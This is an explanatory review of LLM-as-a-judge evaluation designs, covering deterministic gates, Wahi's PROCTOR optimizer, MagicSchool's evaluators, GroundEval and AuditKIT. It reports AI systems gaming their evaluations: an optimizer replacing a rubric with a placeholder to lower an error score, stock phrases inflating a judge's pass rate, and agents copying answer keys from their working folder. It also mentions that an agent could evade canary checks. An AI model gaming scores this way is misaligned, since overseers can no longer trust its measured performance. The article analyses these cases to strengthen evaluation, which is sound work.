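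Letting a judge block work, however, can be low-stakes if the work is easy to do without. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) describes how Netflix uses a judge to check one-sentence explanations of why a viewer might like a title. If an explanation fails, another model rewrites it using the judge's comments, and the system discards any explanation still in doubt. Leaving out an explanation does little harm, but the viewer might trust Netflix less after seeing a misleading one.

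The system wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during a trial, and people regrade about 300 a week to check the judge. Even if those 300 are a random sample and contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or thousands of errors a week. That rate may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for refunds.

### Dividing the work

With a deterministic gate, a program checks the work before the judge does. The judge can still reject work that the program accepts, but it can't overrule a rejection.

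Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 100 of which break the shop's policy. A program stops 50 of the bad refunds and none of the good ones. A judge rejects 70% of bad refunds and 20% of good ones, and its errors are independent of the program's. If both have to approve a refund, 15 bad ones go through, and the judge rejects 180 good ones. If approval from either is enough, 65 bad ones go through, compared with 50 under the program alone.

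Another design gives the judge only the criteria that no program can test. The shop's test would check whether the crash is gone, and the judge would assess whether the note explains the cause. The judge then doesn't grade anything a test can check more reliably, but this doesn't make its verdicts on the remaining criteria more accurate.

A model can also write a check instead of grading the runs itself. It drafts the check from a policy or an example run, a person corrects the draft, and a program applies it to every run. The person then reviews one check instead of thousands of verdicts, but a mistake left in the check can affect them all. Rabinovich and colleagues found that some models write much less accurate checks than others.

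The last common design sends doubtful cases to people. A case may count as doubtful if two judges disagree, if one judge changes its verdict when asked again, or if evidence is missing. This design misses errors when the verdicts are consistent and no evidence is missing. Im's main judge, for example, nearly always repeated its verdicts, so asking it again would have sent very few of its many errors to a person.

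### An optimizer that deleted the rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a deterministic gate in use. Wahi spent several months running systems that improve prompts automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts. In each round, a model called the optimizer rewrites the prompt, and the system runs the new version on test cases and keeps it if the score doesn't fall.

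In an early prototype, an optimizer revised the prompt of a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. The optimizer was supposed to bring the judge's scores closer to a set of reference scores, but it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without scores, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing score.

The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The system therefore adopted the empty rubric, and only a human audit caught it. The rule that filled in the 3s caused this failure even though it was deterministic, so deterministic programs aren't necessarily safe.

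Wahi describes eleven kinds of failure in four classes, according to where the error entered. The table gives one example from each class.

| Source of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| The judge | Code contained exposed passwords and catch-all blocks that hid every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. |
| The software around the judge | An agent returned correct findings as a list instead of the expected format, and the scoring program crashed. |
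| The labels | A loading error marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The optimizer then deleted the instructions for finding such omissions. |
| Exploiting the score | The optimizer added stock phrases that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. |

The catch-all blocks have the same fault as agent B's repair. The judge detected them but wrongly classified them as good practice, so telling it to read more carefully probably wouldn't have helped.

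Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewording its rubric. After four rounds of changes, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference on 23 of 54 codebases, down from 25 at the start. Asking for the reasoning before the score then raised the figure to 28. Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge work better than instructions. The evidence for this is weak, because 28 is only three more than the starting figure, and the reference scores for 39 of the 54 codebases came from another model, tuned to match senior engineers.

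### Two approvals and a measurement

Wahi's answer to these failures is a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. A critic diagnoses the failed cases, an optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and a judge called the Teacher grades the draft. None of them has tools. An orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved changes under two rules:

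apply a change only if M = 1 and T = 1

keep it only if new pass rate ≥ old pass rate

M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, and T is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The mechanical checks normally limit each change to one new example and two edited instructions. They also reject any change that tells the agent to open files or run commands, and they confirm that the prompt still has a valid structure and specifies the same output format. The Teacher can't override a failed check.

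The Teacher handles questions that no mechanical check can answer, such as whether a new rule is general or only fits the test cases. For example, a limit on contract length may come from a professional standard, or the optimizer may have guessed the number from three failed cases. Wahi points out that the two rules can have identical wording. If they do, the Teacher can't tell them apart by reading them either, unless it knows the standard.

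When a suite has at least 20 test cases, PROCTOR hides some of them from the models that propose and grade changes in order to detect memorization. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about generalization. However, the gain on the hidden cases amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case.

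### Cases that no honest agent can pass

Some of Wahi's early agents could read files in their working folder, which held results from earlier tests. The agents found the expected answers there, copied them, and got a perfect score on a suite of 47 contract cases.

One of those cases revealed the copying because its expected answer, through an authoring mistake, listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. An agent would not reach that answer by honestly reading the contract, so one that gave it must have seen the answer key.

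Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. An honest agent can pass at most 46 of 47 cases if one is a canary, so a perfect score triggers an audit. Checking the canary's result as well as the total would also catch an agent that copies the canary's answer but fails another case. The method can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated, but it can miss an agent that copies only some answers or that recognizes the canary and fails it on purpose.

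After Wahi removed the old results and the agents' file tools, the score on the contract suite fell from 100% to 68.1%. Scores on five other suites fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. These drops may overstate the effect of copying, because the agents also lost their tools. In one test without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a file it could no longer open. All four passed once Wahi changed the prompt.

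### What the gates caught and what remained

The log records 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of optimization across ten suites. In six of those 13 cases, the change passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher approved it, but the pass rate then fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher reads a proposed change but doesn't see its effects, so these failures showed up only when the pass rate was measured.

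Some of the other entries are weaker evidence for the design. The mechanical check rejected two changes for adding more than one example, but the optimizer's instructions allowed three. The log also includes the deletion of the rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the prototype adopted that change until a person noticed. The 13 entries are therefore not all harmful changes that the finished system prevented.

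The final measurement also depends on a judge more than Wahi suggests. On the contract suites with free-form answers, a judge decides whether each answer passes, so the rule for keeping a change compares two scores from a judge. The stock phrases that raised the pass rate for reasoning to 80% would easily satisfy that rule. Only the Teacher, which is also a judge, could then stop them.

Wahi acknowledges that the Teacher may have the same faults as other judges. The optimizer gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections, so an approved third draft may be better or may just suit the Teacher better. The check for forbidden instructions catches only listed phrasings. Wahi also says three kinds of failure have no deterministic remedy, including judges that treat a typo as more serious than an illegal contract term and judges that reject correct reasoning because its wording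 differs from the reference.

The suites had between 9 and 100 cases. Most had fewer than 20, so one case could move their scores by more than five points, and a slightly harmful change could be kept by chance. All the models came from the same family, so it is hard to know whether other models would fail in the same ways.

The gates use too little compute to justify leaving them out. On the 100-case suite, diagnosing, drafting and grading a change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. The mechanical checks added almost nothing. None of the gates rejected anything in that run, which Wahi describes as normal.

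### MagicSchool's false alarms

Wahi's judges were often too lenient, but those at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students, raised far too many alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 evaluators deployed there, each a judge that looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandled student safety or language above a student's grade level. They run after a conversation and send flags to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change. A separate system handles urgent alerts to teachers.

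Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second judge re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, the provider upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could attribute the drop to the judge rather than the product.

The team made three changes:

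- Many evaluators now run the same judge up to five times and raise a flag only if every run fails the response. One pass ends the process, and cases with split verdicts go to a lower-priority list.
- Each evaluator uses whichever of three models suited it best: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Softer rubrics reserve a fail for clear and serious problems. The rubric for flattery, for example, used to fail a response for three phrases of strong praise. It now requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

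On 2,482 synthetic test conversations, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. According to the team's audits, 24 of the earlier flags and 43 of the later ones were real failures, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

People checked all 88 flags in the later audit, but fixed rules dismissed many of the flags in the earlier one. If those rules wrongly dismissed 100 real failures, precision before the changes would have been 3%, so the improvement would still be large. But the number of real failures found would have fallen from 124 to 43 instead of rising. The audits are therefore much better evidence that the analysts' queue improved than that the evaluators still catch as many failures.

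Most of the confirmed failures were also simple. Of the later flags, 30 were for responses that were malformed or cut off, and all 30 were real failures. A program could probably catch some of these, for instance by checking whether a response stops mid-sentence. Only 13 of the other 58 flags were real failures, a precision of 22%.

Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test each change separately, but they did try repeated verdicts alone on three evaluators, for student safety, discrimination and factual accuracy. Requiring three fails instead of one reduced flags by about 40% on average. If the false alarms had been random, three in a row would have been extremely rare, and nearly all the flags would have disappeared. So the judge probably repeats most of its errors, and repeated verdicts can't remove those. The team credits the rubric changes with most of the gain.

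Requiring every run to return a fail also makes misses more likely. If a judge catches a borderline failure 80% of the time and its runs are independent, all five runs catch it only 33% of the time. To guard against missing serious failures, the team wrote 570 responses with obvious violations, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. The final versions of the evaluators caught all of them.

That result offers limited reassurance, because most of the original evaluators had also caught all their severe cases and the team had deliberately left out borderline ones. The team also generally dropped cases on which judges and human reviewers disagreed, though it doesn't report doing so for the student-safety cases. For an evaluator with only 12 cases, a perfect result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team also chose the final settings using the same test conversations on which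 it reported the drop in flags, so the drop may be smaller on new conversations.

Five other evaluators, which check whether a response followed its instructions, still raised too many flags to be deployed. Each has to read a long set of instructions that differs between conversations. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it would be better to pick the most important instructions and build a separate evaluator for each.

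### What GroundEval and AuditKIT leave to a judge

*GroundEval* and AuditKIT are tools for building such systems, and they draw the line between programs and judges in different places. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, leaves the judge nothing. The tool scores an agent's answer and the evidence it used, based on records of what the agent searched, opened and cited. It asks three kinds of question:

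- Could a particular employee have known a fact on a particular date, given the files that person could open?
- Did one event lead to another, according to linked records and not just because it came first?
- If the agent reports that a document doesn't exist, did it look in all the places where the document should be?

For the third kind, a correct "no" counts for only 30% of the score and the search counts for the other 70%, so an agent that guesses correctly without looking scores poorly.

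In one of Flynt's cases, two judges scored an answer at least 0.85 out of 1, but GroundEval gave it 0 because the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on. The answer alone doesn't show which documents the agent opened. A judge might detect the fault if it had the full log, so this one case doesn't show that judges in general can't.

GroundEval needs a machine-readable contract that specifies the required searches, permitted files and relevant dates. The software drafts one by observing an agent's run, and a human reviewer corrects it before any scoring. This is close to the design in which a model writes the checks. The scores are exactly repeatable, but their accuracy depends on the contract. If the reviewer omits a place where a document might be, an agent that fails to search there still gets full marks. Flynt leaves out style, persuasiveness and other subjective qualities.

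*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a library that combines many kinds of measurement but keeps judges' scores separate from the rest. For example, a judge can decide whether the retrieved documents support each claim in an answer, while other metrics measure how many words the answer shares with the documents. AuditKIT doesn't average the two under one name. It also separates evidence that a task succeeded, such as the final state of a database, from measures of how closely the agent followed an expected path.

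The way AuditKIT handles missing evidence would have prevented the failure in Wahi's prototype. If AuditKIT can't read a judge's verdict, it records an error instead of a score. If there is no final state to check, it records the outcome as "unknown" rather than as a fail. It leaves these cases out of its averages and counts them separately in its report.

That count matters because leaving cases out can also mislead. Suppose an agent passes 60 of the 70 runs that a program can check, and the other 30 runs have no usable evidence. The success rate on the checked runs is 86%, but the true rate across all 100 runs could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

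### Advice on using several judges

Google published advice on auditing AI judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises teams to check whether a judge gives the same work the same score each time, compare its scores with those of human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement, and use more than one judge. Google suggests giving each judge a single criterion and running at least two different models on the same work.

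Only comparing a judge's grades with experts' grades can show whether the judge is right. Google says that agreement between several judges can help teams detect a decline in quality without immediate human review, but this fails when the judges share a misconception.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026), an article from Amazon, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that three near-identical models don't outvote one that differs from them. But two judges may also agree because both are accurate, so a team with gold labels should check whether the judges' errors coincide, rather than whether their outputs do.

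Apollo Research (2026) found that combining different judge models worked better than asking the same judge again. The study inserted failures into recorded coding sessions and had judges rate their severity, for 2,904 trajectories in total. The judges also differed in strictness, with Gemini 2.5 Flash among the harsher ones and Claude Sonnet and Opus giving more conservative scores. If a team sends every run above a certain severity to a person, the choice of judge can affect which runs that person reviews.

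### High stakes and no program to check them

Keeping AI judges out of high-stakes decisions works well when a program can make the decision instead. But safety, honesty and compliance with policy are often high-stakes and hard to check with a program. No test suite can decide whether a chatbot responded properly to a student in distress. Shergadwala (2026) argues in *The Stability Trap* that, in human resources, companies need audits that are reproducible and can cover large volumes of work. If such a company doesn't use AI judges and has too few people to read the work, the work goes ungraded.

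A program can often check these criteria in part. It can't decide whether an agent is honest, but it can compare the claim "I checked the booking date" with the agent's tool calls. It can also confirm that an agent opened only permitted files or, as Im's rule did, that it left the records alone when it should have. These checks miss false reassurances and subtle breaches of policy, so they only reduce the problem.

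For the rest, a judge can be allowed to stop work or call a person, but not to approve anything alone. In the refund example, the judge stopped 35 bad refunds that the program had missed and held up 180 good ones, about five for each bad one. That may be too many for small refunds, but for conversations with students in distress, reading five harmless ones to find one that went wrong would be well worth the time.

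MagicSchool uses judges to assess the handling of student safety, but it doesn't rely on them alone. A separate system alerts teachers in real time, and analysts decide whether to change the product. A single pass is enough to clear a response, which suits a crowded review queue. Rohlfs and colleagues say this rule would be wrong for front-line moderation, where a missed failure could directly harm a student. It would make more sense there to send a response to a person after any single fail.

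A judge that can only stop work still has to recognize the problem. In Im's study, a model that checked proposed changes to customers' records didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. People therefore need to read some of the work that has passed every check, but a random sample often misses rare failures. If one conversation in 1,000 mishandles a student's safety, a random sample of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of including no such failure.

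Planted failures help test a judge because the team knows where they are. MagicSchool rejected one version of its safety rubric after the rubric passed a planted response that helped with homework but ignored a student's signs of distress. Such tests show whether a judge catches the failures somebody thought to plant, but they provide little evidence about milder or unfamiliar ones. Finding those may require people to read more of the work.

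### What field reports can show without a control group

A single well-documented case, such as Wahi's prototype adopting an empty rubric, is enough to prove that a failure can happen. But Wahi recorded failures while working on other things, so the eleven kinds in the report may not be the most common ones, and the report can't show how often they occur elsewhere.

Showing that a design works is harder. MagicSchool compared its old and new evaluators on the same conversations, so a change in the conversations can't explain the drop in flags. But the team changed the models, rubrics and number of runs at the same time, so a company that copied only the repeated runs might see much less improvement. Wahi compared scores before and after removing the answer key, but left the comparison of PROCTOR with an ordinary optimizer to a companion paper.

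A controlled test would start two optimizers from the same prompt, with the same test cases and number of rounds. One would keep changes based on the judge's score alone, while the other would also require each change to pass the mechanical checks. People who didn't know which optimizer had produced each prompt would then grade the results on new cases. Repeating this from several starting prompts would show whether the mechanical checks improve the final result and how many good changes they block. A version with the mechanical checks but no Teacher would show whether the judge adds anything.
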